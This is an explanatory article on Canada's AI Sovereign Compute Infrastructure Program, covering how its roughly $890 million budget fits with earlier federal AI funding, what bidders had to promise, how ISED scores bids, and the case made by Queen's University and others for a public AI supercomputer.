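# Canada's AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program: the call to build a public AI supercomputer

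## What Canada opened on April 15, 2026, and where the money comes from

The AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program (SCIP) is a Canadian federal program to build and run a national public supercomputer for artificial intelligence. The Government of Canada opened the competition for the work on April 15, 2026, with the news release *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). In the release, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation, argued that Canada is already at the forefront of AI and that its researchers, institutions and companies now need "access to large-scale computing power" inside the country.

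The federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) runs the program. ISED is offering about $890 million over seven fiscal years, starting with 2026–27, to design, build and operate the machine, according to its web page *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*. (All sums here are in Canadian dollars.) Universities, colleges and not-for-profits incorporated in Canada could apply, alone or as the lead of a consortium with companies. Applications were open from April 15 until 1 p.m. Eastern Time on June 1. ISED wants to give the whole sum to one recipient, according to *SCIP Call for Applications* (2026), the slides for a webinar it held in May.

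According to the program's *FAQ*, ISED will pay for the supercomputer through a contribution agreement, a contract under which it funds the recipient's costs, and the recipient will choose the suppliers and make the purchases. The funding is "up to approximately" $890 million, according to the *Program guide* for applicants, and ISED can't commit any of it until Parliament has approved the spending and an agreement has been signed.

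The April call covers only the part of the program that ISED calls the Infrastructure Build Layer, which includes the hardware, the data centre around it and the staff who keep both working. ISED will separately choose a provider for the National Service Layer, which will handle user support, training, data services and the allocation of time on the machine.

### What an AI supercomputer is

"Compute" is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images, which do many simple calculations at once. Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. A single GPU would take far too long, so engineers split the work across hundreds or thousands of them. The chips must exchange partial results at every step, and slow links between them leave expensive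 hardware idle.

A supercomputer is a large set of processors with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one problem. ISED therefore asks bidders to describe the memory, storage, cooling, power supply and links between chips, as well as the GPUs.

Canada already has public supercomputers. The University of Toronto's Trillium handles jobs such as simulating oceans and modelling stars, as Scott (2026) reported in *Inside the GTA facility housing one of Canada’s most powerful supercomputers*. Simon Fraser University in British Columbia launched Fir in September 2025 with $80 million of public money. Fir ranked 78th in the world that November, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Canada needs a builder for one of the world’s most powerful supercomputers*. SCIP's budget is about eleven times Fir's public funding, but it also has to pay for years of operation.

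A public supercomputer and a commercial data centre may hold the same chips, but they differ in who pays first and who gets access. A commercial developer needs large purchase commitments from customers before lenders will finance construction. Demand in late 2026 was so strong that developers could choose among buyers, and smaller Canadian startups were losing out, as the technology news site BetaKit reported in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). With a public machine, the government pays before anyone books time on it, so the operator doesn't need a large customer to get a loan. Whoever allocates the time can give it to a doctoral student with no budget. The distinction isn't absolute, since ISED wants bidders to set aside a portion of the machine for industry and lets them propose charging for it.

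Scale is harder to compare because ISED has not yet set SCIP's electricity supply, which is how the industry measures data centres, or its number of GPUs. ISED attributes the lack of a GPU count to fluctuating chip prices. The government's promise of "one of the most advanced" AI supercomputing systems therefore can't yet be checked against a figure. For existing capacity, a Boston Consulting Group report cited by BetaKit put Canada's available AI data centres at 300 megawatts. The telecom company Bell plans a single site in Saskatchewan with four times that.

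SCIP's rules define a "sovereign" system as one located and governed in Canada, with its data, operational control and decision-making kept in the country.

### From the 2024 package to the 2026 call

The money goes back to the federal budget of April 2024, in which the government announced a $2.4 billion package for AI. Officials itemized it in ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing from June 2026 that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament. By far the largest item was $2 billion for computing. The rest had little to do with supercomputers:

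- $200 million for regional development agencies to help AI startups and speed up adoption
- $100 million for a National Research Council program to help small and medium-sized businesses build and deploy AI
- $50 million for workers whose jobs AI affects
- $50 million to create the Canadian AI Safety Institute

Over the summer of 2024 the government consulted more than 1,000 people and organizations about the computing money, and in December it published the resulting strategy. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the money into three parts. Up to $700 million goes to the AI Compute Challenge, for commercial AI data centres in Canada. Up to $300 million goes to the AI Compute Access Fund, which reimburses companies for part of their computing costs. Up to $1 billion goes to public infrastructure.

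SCIP is part of that last billion and was first allocated $705 million. Another $95 million was for a smaller secure facility where government and industry could do research, some of it for national security. The remaining $200 million was for quicker help. It would add capacity at the three national AI institutes (Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton), the National Research Council and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a federally funded not-for-profit that coordinates computing for researchers across the country. It would also fund VITAL, a project for AI computing on Canadian health data.

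At that point, Ottawa planned to contract a private firm to build and operate the large new facility, Hemmadi (2024) reported on the day of the launch in *Canada to spend hundreds of millions to build new AI supercomputer*.

ISED then called for statements of interest on February 27, 2025, asking organizations to describe what they would build without yet bidding for the contract. For-profit firms could take part on the same terms as universities and not-for-profits. The fullest public account of that round is *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Infrastructure Program SOI Post-Submission Town Hall* (2025), a set of slides from May 2025 by one of the participants, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. The Alliance consulted more than 750 people from universities, industry and government, collected 125 offers of partnership and submitted its statement on May 3.

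The Alliance also talked to its rivals. It counted at least five major efforts from post-secondary institutions and said most companies were pursuing the Compute Challenge instead. It described most submissions as pitches for particular sites, some of which lacked the power, zoning or even ownership that a supercomputer would need. The Alliance had an interest in portraying the proposals as weak and scattered, since it was proposing a consolidated national system run by a national public body. ISED has not published the statements needed to check its account.

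The Alliance told its audience that the funding was insufficient. It sketched three ways to divide the $705 million. Between $505 million and $605 million would go to capital and operating costs, and the remaining $100 million to $200 million would go to programs and services for users.

Six months later the government raised the total. Budget 2025, tabled in November 2025, proposed $925.6 million over five years for large-scale public AI infrastructure. The April 2026 call differed from the earlier plan in two ways. User services had moved out of the builder's budget and into the separate National Service Layer. Companies could also join a bid but no longer lead one. The lead had to be a university or a not-for-profit, whereas sixteen months earlier the government had planned to hire a private firm. ISED ties this restriction to the program's sovereignty requirements.

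### How the totals fit together

Five sums are now cited in connection with the supercomputer. Because they overlap, the actual total is far below the nearly $7 billion they add up to.

| Sum | What it covers | When | How it relates to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion | The whole federal AI package, including items unrelated to computing | April 2024 | Contains the $2 billion |
| $2 billion | The compute strategy, public and commercial | Budgeted April 2024, launched December 2024 | Contains the $705 million |
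| $705 million | SCIP's first allocation | December 2024 strategy | Part of the strategy's $1 billion for public infrastructure |
| $925.6 million | Large-scale public AI infrastructure, over five years | November 2025 | $800 million from earlier plans, $125.6 million new |
| $890 million | The builder's part of SCIP, over seven fiscal years | April 2026 | A maximum, drawn from Budgets 2024 and 2025 |

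The first two amounts are easy to confuse. In its report on the April call, *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer*, BetaKit valued the compute strategy at $2.4 billion, which is the figure for the whole package. Senator Katherine Hay distinguished the two in a 2025 question to the government's leader in the Senate (*Question Period*), describing a $2.4 billion fund that included $2 billion for computing and infrastructure.

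Budget 2025 caused more confusion. The Senate of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2025) records that on November 6, 2025, Hay asked how the 2024 money would work alongside "another $1 billion in Budget 2025," but the budget did not add another billion. The technology site MobileSyrup correctly reported that week that $800 million of the $925.6 million came from funds the government had set aside in 2024.

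The spending table in *Budget 2025* (2025) confirms that most of the money is not new. It lists $946 million for AI over five years, then subtracts $800 million that earlier plans already provided for and $21 million that departments will find in their existing budgets. That leaves $125 million, so about 87 percent of the total is not new. (The $946 million is larger than $925.6 million because it includes a small Statistics Canada program, which accounts for the $21 million.) The Dais, a policy institute, similarly put the share at almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding in *Reflections on Canada’s 2025 Federal Budget*.

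In the yearly columns, the two subtractions cancel the AI line for the first three years, 2025–26 to 2027–28. All of the new money falls in 2028–29 and 2029–30, at roughly $63 million a year. Budget 2025 increased the supercomputer's budget, but it added no money for the period when the builder would be ordering its first chips.

The $800 million probably combines SCIP's original $705 million with the $95 million for the secure facility. The amounts match exactly, although the government does not set out the sum. If so, subtracting the facility's $95 million from the Budget 2025 total leaves $830.6 million, less than the $890 million on offer to the builder. ISED still listed the facility at $95 million in June 2026, but it also still listed SCIP at $705 million, two months after opening a call for $890 million, so its figures may simply repeat the 2024 plan. The supercomputer may have absorbed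 some of the facility's money. Alternatively, part of the $890 million may come from later years, since the Budget 2025 table stops in March 2030 and the call runs to March 2033.

The last two rows of the table, $925.6 million and $890 million, differ by $35.6 million, which is not part of the April call. It is also unclear what this money is for, because ISED does not explain it on its program page or in the guide, the slides or the FAQ. When asked how it had arrived at $890 million, the department said only that the 2024 and 2025 federal budgets had set the amount.

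The most natural guess is that the $35.6 million is for the National Service Layer, since ISED told bidders to leave that layer's costs out of their budgets. That would be a small budget for the job, since the lowest of the Alliance's three scenarios had $100 million for programs and services, almost three times as much. The money could also cover ISED's own administrative costs. The two totals cover different spans of years, so the $35.6 million may not be separate funding.

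The $890 million commitment averages about $127 million a year over seven fiscal years, but the average is a poor guide to actual payments because a supercomputer's hardware takes a large share of the money early on. The budget's AI line rises from $5 million in 2025–26 to $11 million, $186 million and $677 million in the next three years, then falls to $67 million. More than 70 percent of it is in 2028–29, the fiscal year that begins in April 2028. That roughly fits the call's timetable. ISED wants significant service within about 18 months of signing, so an agreement at the end of 2026 would mean a working machine around the middle of 2028.

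### Where the selection stands

At the May webinar, ISED said it expected to notify the successful applicant in the fall of 2026. It had not announced a winner as of early December, but fall runs until December 21, so the expected period had not yet ended.

Two federal announcements in November could be mistaken for the award, but both concerned help for companies. In Budget 2026, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 megawatts of sovereign computing in privately financed data centres, using financial tools such as guarantees. On November 25, ISED issued an advisory titled *Government of Canada to make announcement on AI compute* (2026). Solomon's announcement was the next phase of the AI Compute Access Fund, by then worth $1 billion, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs under AI Compute Access*.

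ISED may already have notified a recipient. It expected to do so in the fall, it can do so privately, and it does not release information about applicants. The two sides must then negotiate the contribution agreement, in which ISED can add conditions on matters such as purchasing. The 18 months for delivery start when they sign it. An applicant spends money at its own risk until ISED confirms it as the recipient.

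## What bidders had to promise and how bids are scored

Each bidder sent ISED a completed eleven-section form by June 1, along with financial statements, engineering drawings, a staffing plan and proof of a power supply. ISED's program guide is the main authority on what the department wanted in each section and how it will score the answers. The guide prevails where press reports have described the rules as stricter than they are.

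### Two layers

In the guide, ISED divides the work of running the machine into 43 services. Fourteen belong only to the Infrastructure Build Layer, whose operator looks after the building, controls who enters it, repairs the hardware, manages storage and networks, and runs the scheduler, the software that decides when each waiting job runs and on which chips. Twenty belong to the National Service Layer, including the help desk and the allocation of computing time. The two operators share the other nine, which mostly cover cybersecurity, identity checks, common software and joint governance.

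ISED has assigned allocation to the service provider and scheduling to the builder. If the service provider grants a laboratory 100,000 GPU-hours for the year, the builder's scheduler still determines whether the laboratory's job starts tonight or next week. If the queue rules favour very large jobs, a group with many small ones can wait a long time to use hours it has already been granted. The two operators will have to agree on these rules.

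Bidders had to plan for this cooperation without knowing who the other party would be. In May, ISED promised in its FAQ only to provide updates on the Service Layer "as available". Bidders still had to show that their system would work with the layer's accounts, security rules and allocation process, and with the public supercomputers that researchers already use.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada already does much of what ISED describes as the Service Layer's job. It says it supports 26,000 researchers, with more than 230 support staff across the country. It is also leading "one of several bids" for money from the federal compute strategy, Western News (2026) reported in May. The guide does not bar one organization from holding both layers. If the Alliance won the build and then took on the services too, it would have fewer coordination problems, but there would be no separate service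 provider to complain when the machine ran badly.

### One recipient, which can't be a company

An organization could lead only one application but could join any number of others as a partner, so the same university or chip supplier may appear in several competing bids.

The program will fund one recipient, but Hemmadi reported that bidders could spread their computing clusters over more than one place, and ISED asked them for the location of their "site(s)." Queen's University in Ontario and Simon Fraser University in British Columbia planned a bid with two sites. According to The Queen's Journal's *Queen's, Simon Fraser University partner on bid for national supercomputing system*, Queen's would host a machine meant to rank among the world's top 10 and Simon Fraser a smaller one in the top 25. Users would start a project on the smaller system and move it to the larger one as it grew. The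 guide provides for one national system, although the student newspaper, writing before the call opened, described the program as funding "systems across the country."

The lead, which must be a post-secondary institution or not-for-profit incorporated in Canada, signs the contribution agreement and is accountable to the government for the money. On its program page, ISED links this restriction on who can lead to sovereignty but doesn't explain the connection.

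The rule is probably meant to prevent a foreign takeover of the lead bidder during the seven-year agreement, which is a sensible concern. A Canadian company that leads a bid today could have an American parent next year, whereas a university has no shares for a foreign buyer to acquire. But the rule is based only on legal form and place of incorporation, so it excludes a data-centre firm whose owners are all Canadian and allows a Canadian not-for-profit whose members are mostly foreign. ISED would have to catch any problem with the not-for-profit in a separate check on who controls the project.

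ISED's 2025 call for statements of interest, which was still open to for-profit firms, had four criteria, none of them about ownership. Data Center Dynamics listed them as expertise in Canada's AI ecosystem, technical capacity, management and leadership, and a financial contribution.

Companies can still contribute a great deal as partners. Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), a law firm's note to prospective bidders, describes the rule as an opportunity for companies to work with institutions that want industry expertise. Queen's and Simon Fraser brought in the telecom company Bell, which would help develop the Ontario facility and expand capacity in British Columbia, according to Academica's *Queen's, SFU sign MOU focused on creation of supercomputing system*.

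A partner could own the hardware. Under the guide, a Canadian entity needs only contractual control of the core computing and storage equipment, although BetaKit described the future machine as "Canadian-owned." Leasing is an eligible cost if the bidder can show that the lease meets the sovereignty rules. So a university could lead a bid in which a company owns the building, leases out the chips and supplies many of the engineers. The university would remain responsible for the result, which is presumably why ISED asked each lead for three years of financial statements and an explanation of how it would keep its partners' spending within the rules.

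The federal government is funding the supercomputer through a contribution. The Government of Canada's *Transfer payments* defines a contribution as a payment that has performance conditions, that the recipient must account for, and that the government can audit. The government acquires no goods or assets in return. The supercomputer is publicly funded and has a public purpose, but its legal owner will be whoever the winning bid names.

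### The machine

ISED set no minimum speed or project size and did not specify a number of GPUs. Bidders had to work out how many advanced GPUs the budget would cover, along with the links, memory, storage, cooling and power needed to keep them in use.

If ISED had asked for a fixed number of GPUs in April, say 10,000, and prices had then risen by a third, every bid would have been short of money before the department read it. Leaving the number open avoids this but makes bids hard to compare. One bidder may offer more chips and another fewer but faster ones, and each count depends on that bidder's guess about prices a year or two ahead.

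Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, thought the number of GPUs was the first thing ISED wanted bidders to maximize. He also noticed that the call allowed about 750 words for the whole system description and seemed to require much more detail about the site than about the computer. For a machine in this price range, 750 words is very little. Bidders could add detail in the attached technical documents, but those are mostly drawings and manufacturers' specifications, which describe the parts but don't justify the design.

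The design had to be modular, so that the operator could add or replace blocks of chips without rebuilding the whole system. Bidders had to state the largest number of GPUs their system could support and estimate how performance would change as it approached that limit. They also had to describe at least three typical jobs for Canadian researchers or companies, with performance targets, and identify the kinds of work the machine would handle poorly. This last requirement is useful because chips for AI training save time by using low-precision arithmetic, which some physics and engineering simulations can't tolerate, so one machine is unlikely to serve all users equally well.

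ISED prefers a proven design. A bidder whose system closely matched a working supercomputer had to name that machine and attach its documentation. A bidder proposing a new design had to explain how it could still be built quickly. Bidders also had to include Canadian hardware, software and services wherever feasible, and to leave room for new kinds of AI chips and quantum components. These aims conflict, because the quickest way to build a dependable AI supercomputer is to copy one that already runs, and the copy would use the same foreign chips. A bidder could reconcile them by building the main system from standard parts and setting aside a small section for Canadian technology, and the list of the builder's services does include an "experimental systems and compute testbed."

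### Eighteen months to significant service

In the guide, ISED sets a target of "significant" but partial service from the machine about 18 months after signing the contribution agreement. Each bidder proposed its own date for full capacity. Two reports described stricter terms than the guide's. BetaKit counted the 18 months from selection, and Hemmadi reported that the supercomputer must be operational within 18 months.

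The guide sets no threshold for significant service in GPUs, users or share of the final system, and the FAQ allows construction in phases. A builder could switch on a first block of chips at month 18, open it to a few hundred researchers and say that it had met the target. ISED can prevent this when it negotiates the agreement, because a contribution comes with performance conditions and the department could set a numerical target for each phase.

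The award has been delayed from the fall. On October 30, Solomon said the announcement would come "early in the new year" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). If the two sides signed between January and March 2027, the 18 months would end between July and September 2028. Negotiations could easily push that later.

To show that the schedule was realistic, bidders submitted a timeline with milestones, a list of permits and the status of each, and proof of "pre-approved agreements with suppliers." Such agreements are hard to get because a chip vendor has little reason to hold scarce GPUs for a customer that may lose the competition and has no federal money yet. A university with a large company as its partner can rely on that company's credit and its standing with the vendor, while one bidding alone would probably have only a quote.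 A quote from May 2026 may be of little use to a builder that orders in the spring of 2027.

The call was open for less than seven weeks. That is too short to arrange a site, a power supply, a consortium and supplier agreements from scratch, so the serious bidders must have started long before. Queen's had submitted a statement of interest in 2025, and its vice-principal for research, Nancy Ross, told The Queen's Journal that she had been working on the project for a couple of years.

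### Site, power and security

Bidders could build on new land or expand an existing facility. They had to identify who ultimately controls the site and disclose any foreign interest in that owner, however indirect. They needed special justification to buy land. SCIP can fund land and buildings only if the department gets authority from Parliament and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending. A bidder that already has a building therefore carries less risk than one that needs SCIP to pay for one.

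ISED asked bidders how many megawatts of power were available at the site now, how many would be available 18 months after signing and at full deployment, and how many might be available beyond that. It accepted several kinds of evidence, from a signed supply contract, which obliges someone to deliver the electricity, to a feasibility study by the local utility, which establishes only that delivery is possible. Because the guide accepts either at the application stage, the difference has to show up in the scores for the site's readiness.

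Bidders next addressed cooling. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and air alone often can't carry it away in a dense AI system. Bidders estimated how many millions of litres of water their facility would draw and discharge each year. They also gave its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, while at 1.2, cooling and other overhead add 20 percent to the computers' consumption. ISED set no maximum PUE, but lower values score better if the bidder can back them up.

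Bidders had to provide standard physical security, such as controlled entry, surveillance, fire suppression and backup power. For cybersecurity, ISED wanted separate environments for open academic research, companies' confidential work and sensitive data such as health records, each with its own access rules. It also warned bidders against placing the heaviest restrictions on everyone. For example, a linguist working with public text shouldn't have to go through the controls that protect hospital files.

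### What industry gets

Every bid had to include a plan to give industry "a portion" of the machine. ISED set no minimum or maximum. Bidders could propose to charge companies for confidential work, using a transparent formula for recovering costs.

The guide asked bidders to outline how they "might" reinvest revenue from companies, which could include spending on operations and maintenance as well as new hardware. That is looser than Hemmadi's report that the operator must reinvest the revenue to expand the system. The difference matters to a university or not-for-profit that will have to keep the machine running after the federal money ends. If all the revenue from companies had to go into expansion, the operator could not use any of it for running costs such as electricity.

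The builder's plan for industry overlaps with the Service Layer's job. ISED will score bidders on their eligibility criteria for companies and how they would rank competing requests, but the guide assigns "resource allocation" to the service provider. The winning bidder may therefore have promised its industrial partners something it doesn't have sole authority to deliver.

### What the money covers

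SCIP can pay for buying, leasing, building, maintaining and running the computing system, and for salaries, professional services, data work, training and outreach. It limits "operational expenditures" to 15 percent in most cases, but can allow up to 20. The guide doesn't specify what these percentages apply to. If they apply to the full $890 million, the limits are $133.5 million and $178 million, or about $19 million and $25 million a year over the seven years.

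How tight that limit is depends on what counts as operational. ISED's examples include administrative salaries, management fees, consulting, translation, insurance, travel, audits, and "rent and utilities." Utilities would seem to include electricity, which is among the largest costs of running a supercomputer. But the same list of eligible costs has separate entries, with no limit, for operating computing infrastructure and for operating facilities. The guide's budget instructions also refer to an "allowable indirect cost cap." The more natural reading is that ISED means to limit overhead, not power for the chips. A bidder who read it the other way would have had to find outside money for electricity or propose a smaller machine. ISED says it will specify these expenditures in the agreement, so the winner should know what the limit covers before signing.

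Applicants also had to show that they could attract other funding, though ISED doesn't require a fixed amount for each federal dollar. Bidders listed contributions from provinces, cities, companies and themselves by fiscal year, and separated cash from in-kind contributions such as equipment, floor space and staff time. Separating them is a good precaution because a partner can easily overstate the value of unused floor space.

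Each bidder had to prepare a depreciation schedule listing everything it would buy with the money, its cost, its expected useful life and its remaining value when the funding ends, at the close of fiscal year 2032–33 (March 31, 2033). For example, GPUs bought for $100 million in March 2028 and written down evenly over five years would have no book value by that date, while a $100 million building bought at the same time with a 40-year life would still be worth $87.5 million. ISED can use the schedules to see how much of each bid goes into long-lasting assets, and to spot a bidder that makes its plan look cheaper by assuming chips stay useful for ten years. According to the FAQ, recipients also need a credible plan for financing the machine after the initial phase.

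All of this depends on Parliament, both before and after ISED signs the agreement. Section 40 of the Government of Canada's *Financial Administration Act* (2006) makes payment under every federal contract subject to an appropriation (Parliament's approval of the spending) for the fiscal year in which the payment comes due. A seven-year agreement therefore relies on Parliament granting money each year. The Treasury Board separately approves each program's terms, including who is eligible and for which expenses, according to a Government of Canada briefing for the comptroller general's appearance before a parliamentary committee in October 2024. A lender or chip supplier reading the agreement would notice that the government could abandon a half-built project, though governments seldom do.

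### How ISED chooses

ISED first screens each bid on a pass-or-fail basis. It checks that the applicant is an eligible kind of organization, has sent proof of its status, and meets the sovereignty requirement, which essentially means that Canadians will own or legally control the facility throughout its life. The first two checks take minutes, but the third requires judgment. Torys pointed out that sovereignty is also scored, so a bid that barely meets the requirement at screening can still lose points for it later.

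Bids that pass receive a two-part score. The technical execution part counts for 60 percent and has 21 categories, such as site readiness, system performance and the tools for running the system. The priorities part counts for 40 percent and has 27 categories under five headings: computing capacity (3 categories), speed of delivery (4), future scalability (4), sovereignty and governance (5) and economic impact (11). Government officials assess the bids with advice from Canadian and foreign experts, whom ISED has not named.

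Thirteen categories appear in both parts. They make up the whole of the first three priority headings and two of the five categories under sovereignty and governance:

- **Capacity:** performance of the system's architecture, capacity of the facility, tools and staff for operations
- **Speed:** build plan, hardware availability, readiness of the facility, past experience
- **Scalability:** room to expand the system, room to expand the facility, energy efficiency, cooling
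- **Sovereignty and governance:** security controls, Canadian control of data

ISED publishes no weights for the categories within either part, so the weight of these thirteen can only be estimated. The simplest assumption is that all categories within a part weigh the same. Each technical category is then worth 60 ÷ 21, or about 2.9 points out of 100, and each priorities category is worth 40 ÷ 27, or about 1.5. A category in both parts is worth 60 ÷ 21 + 40 ÷ 27, or about 4.3 points, so the thirteen together are worth about 56.

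Another plausible assumption is that the five priority headings count equally, at 8 points each, regardless of how many categories each contains. The shared categories would then carry even more weight.

| Group of categories | Number | Points if all categories in a part weigh the same | Points if the five priority headings weigh the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both parts | 13 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
| Technical execution only | 8 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
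| Priorities only | 14 | 20.7 | 12.8 |
| Total | 35 | 100 | 100 |

The 60/40 split is misleading under either assumption, because many of the 40 points for priorities go to qualities that the technical part already covers. Only 21 of those 40 points under the first assumption, and 13 under the second, depend on anything else.

Bidders gain the most from having a site with power today, a firm claim on chips and a record of building large systems. Under the first assumption, the four categories on speed are worth 17.4 points, compared with 16.3 for the eleven on economic impact. Five of the thirteen shared categories concern the facility and three concern the computer, which fits Lockwood's impression that ISED cares more about the site than the computer.

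ISED had good reason to insist on evidence of readiness. AI chips age quickly, and a machine that opens two years late has lost much of its value before anyone uses it. In the 2025 round, according to the Alliance, which has an interest in the matter, some proposals were for sites without the power or zoning a supercomputer needs. But ISED could have insisted on evidence openly, by giving readiness a larger weight in one part of the score. Counting it twice also doubles the effect of any mistake, so if assessors put too much faith in a vendor's letter about chip supply, the error raises the bid's score in both parts.

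Hardware availability, one of the shared categories, is also unclear. Bidders earn credit for delivering chips "beyond the minimum deployment threshold," but the guide contains no such threshold. An assessor has to decide what the minimum is before judging how far a bid exceeds it.

Fiscal responsibility counts only once. It covers whether the costs are credible and whether the benefits are in proportion to the public money. Under the first assumption, it is worth 1.5 points, about a third as much as energy efficiency. That seems low for a program of this size, but the budget has a ceiling, so bidders compete mainly on how much they can deliver for a similar sum, and ISED can examine costs again when it negotiates the agreement. Complementary funding is also worth 1.5 points. In 2025 a financial contribution was one of four criteria, and it is now one of 35. This change helps universities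 without a rich partner, although having one would still make it easier to secure chips.

Indigenous participation also counts once and is worth a point and a half. The application form required respect for Indigenous rights and "meaningful engagement throughout all phases of development." The scoring standard is softer. A bidder must show that it has given the matter some thought and, where an opportunity exists, has a credible plan. A community near the site could have a lot at stake, because a data centre may draw heavily on local land, water and electricity.

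Two categories in the priorities part cover industry access. One is for a credible plan to give companies access, and the other is for the rules on allocating capacity to them. They overlap enough that a bidder could answer both with the same few pages. Together they are worth 3 points, less than the 4.3 for cooling.

The unpublished weights could greatly change the margin between two bids. For example, one imaginary bid has a powered site and chips on order, and earns full marks for speed but half marks for economic impact. A second has excellent plans for industry, training and Canadian suppliers, but its site needs work, so it earns half marks for speed and full marks for economic impact. The two tie on everything else. If all categories in a part have equal weight, the first bid wins by half a point, and one assessor's opinion could change the result. If the five headings have equal weight,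 it wins by nearly six points.

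## The case for one large public machine

The government, the bidding universities and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada want a publicly funded supercomputer run by a research institution. Their most detailed arguments come from Ryan Grant, a computer engineer at Queen's University who helped design some of the world's largest supercomputers while working at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. He is also the technical lead on the Queen's bid, so he has a stake in the outcome.

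### Why researchers can't just buy the time

The economic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some research needs hundreds or thousands of GPUs working together on one problem.
2. Companies that rent out GPUs charge more for such runs than most academic groups can pay.
3. The results benefit people outside the group that pays, so a run can be worth its cost to the country even if no group can afford it.
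4. The government should therefore pay for a machine and share it among researchers.

The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from bidders. Nancy Ross, vice-principal for research at Queen's, told The Queen's Journal that researchers buy time on clouds outside Canada, "which is very expensive." Queen's had made the same case to a federal consultation in 2024. After speaking to more than 70 organizations, it reported that suitable cloud GPUs were scarce and prohibitively expensive (Lowey, 2024, *Ottawa should invest part of $2-billion AI infrastructure fund*). Neither account gives a price.

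Grant expected a public machine to be cheaper because users would share it. A laboratory that needs 1,000 GPUs for two weeks a year would leave its own machine idle for the other fifty. Twenty-six such laboratories could keep one machine busy all year, and each would pay a twenty-sixth of the cost. Grant proposed that the government pay to start the project and that users then cover the running costs, plus a little extra towards the next machine.

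These premises support public spending, but not necessarily on a public machine, since Ottawa could pay researchers' cloud bills instead. Universities Canada, which represents 96 institutions, told the 2024 consultation that cloud credits would help until new infrastructure was ready. But it wanted the money to go mainly to national facilities and public institutions, because cloud platforms often tie users to one company's products.

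Researchers could also borrow time on public machines abroad, but Grant argued in January 2026 that this was no longer realistic in the United States, where the Trump administration had cut research funding. "They just won't let us on a lot of those systems," he told Lowey (2026) in *Canada ready to build its own world-class supercomputer*.

That argument has been weaker since October, when Canada joined the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a network with 14 supercomputers. Canadian researchers and businesses will be able to apply for time on JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany, McLauchlan reported. Solomon, the AI minister, said the network offers computing power "no one can build alone," although Canada is paying to build a national machine. But Canadians will have to compete for time on JUPITER, and a country with its own machine has something to offer in return.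 Solomon said Canada would be open to adding its supercomputer to the network.

### The risks of renting from foreign companies

Foreign clouds pose risks besides cost. Customers often build their software around one provider's tools and may have to rebuild much of it to leave, so the provider can raise its prices without losing many of them. Grant told Lowey in 2024 that a provider can also withdraw a service or move data out of Canada, and that a foreign government can put pressure on it. He concluded that Canada needs a machine of its own and should use the cloud only as a supplement.

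When Alberta announced money for the AI institute Amii in July 2026, Solomon said that without its own infrastructure, Canada would "have to rent it," according to Taproot Edmonton's *Province's $50M for Amii to spur commercialization, adoption* (2026). Queen's University's *Laying the groundwork for Canada's AI and data sovereignty* (2025) lists genomic data, bank information and manufacturers' supply chains among the sensitive material Canadians now keep on foreign systems.

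However, a private Canadian company could also meet most of these objections. The telecom company Telus runs a supercomputer that was the country's most powerful in late 2025, according to BetaKit's *Queen's University recruits Ian Karlin from Nvidia*. The security argument therefore supports a Canadian machine, whether public or private. The case for making it public has to rest on price and on access for people who couldn't pay a commercial rate.

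Grant suggested that companies could train their models on the Canadian machine and still offer the finished products through foreign cloud providers. This would keep the training data in Canada, but the products would still depend on those providers, which could raise prices or withdraw service.

### Specialists, suppliers and an advanced technology program

Very large machines have problems that small ones don't. Pockets of heat can form in the liquid cooling, and a sudden crash can disturb the electricity grid enough to cause a blackout. Engineers learn to handle such problems by working on large machines, but Canada doesn't have any. A public supercomputer would let them learn in Canada and give them a reason to stay.

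Queen's cites its own hiring as evidence. In December 2025 it announced that it had recruited Ian Karlin from the chipmaker Nvidia. He had earlier led performance testing for El Capitan, an American machine that was then the world's most powerful. Karlin and Grant told BetaKit that they keep a list of other researchers with "serious interest" in joining. Karlin joined before Queen's had any SCIP money, so the prospect of a large machine seems to attract people, although he also mentioned the state of research in the United States.

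The shortage of specialists is also a reason to doubt the schedule. Grant said Canada didn't have enough people to staff a top-10 centre and would need foreign experts to train staff. He also claimed that he and Karlin were the only people in Canada who had helped design and procure next-generation supercomputers. If he is right, any rival bid lacks important experience, and the Queen's bid depends heavily on the two of them.

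A public machine could also help Canadian hardware and software firms make their first sales. Buyers of large systems want parts that have already worked in one, and a new firm can't prove that until somebody buys from it. In its 2025 slides, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada proposed to test early products and act as a "first customer" for those ready for sale. About 43 percent of the responses it received from potential partners concerned adopting, testing or incubating technology. ISED also wants SCIP to provide a "Canadian-controlled testbed" for domestic technologies.

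Grant argues that buying a computer will not be enough to bring either benefit. He also wants an advanced technology program in which Canadians would learn to design, buy, run and repair such systems while working with domestic firms on the parts. For example, the centre's engineers might find that a network component slows down large jobs, help a Canadian firm develop a better one, test it on a small part of the system and buy the first units. The firm could then show foreign customers that its product works at scale. Without such a program, Grant says, Canada would be "outsourcing production" and remain a customer of other countries' industries.

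The proposal is sensible, but ISED's division of the work complicates it. The builder would operate the testbed, while the separate National Service Layer would provide most of the training. The scoring also rewards fast delivery, which discourages a builder from relying on untested Canadian parts. Grant's program would need its own budget and staff, and ISED could secure both when it negotiates the contribution agreement.

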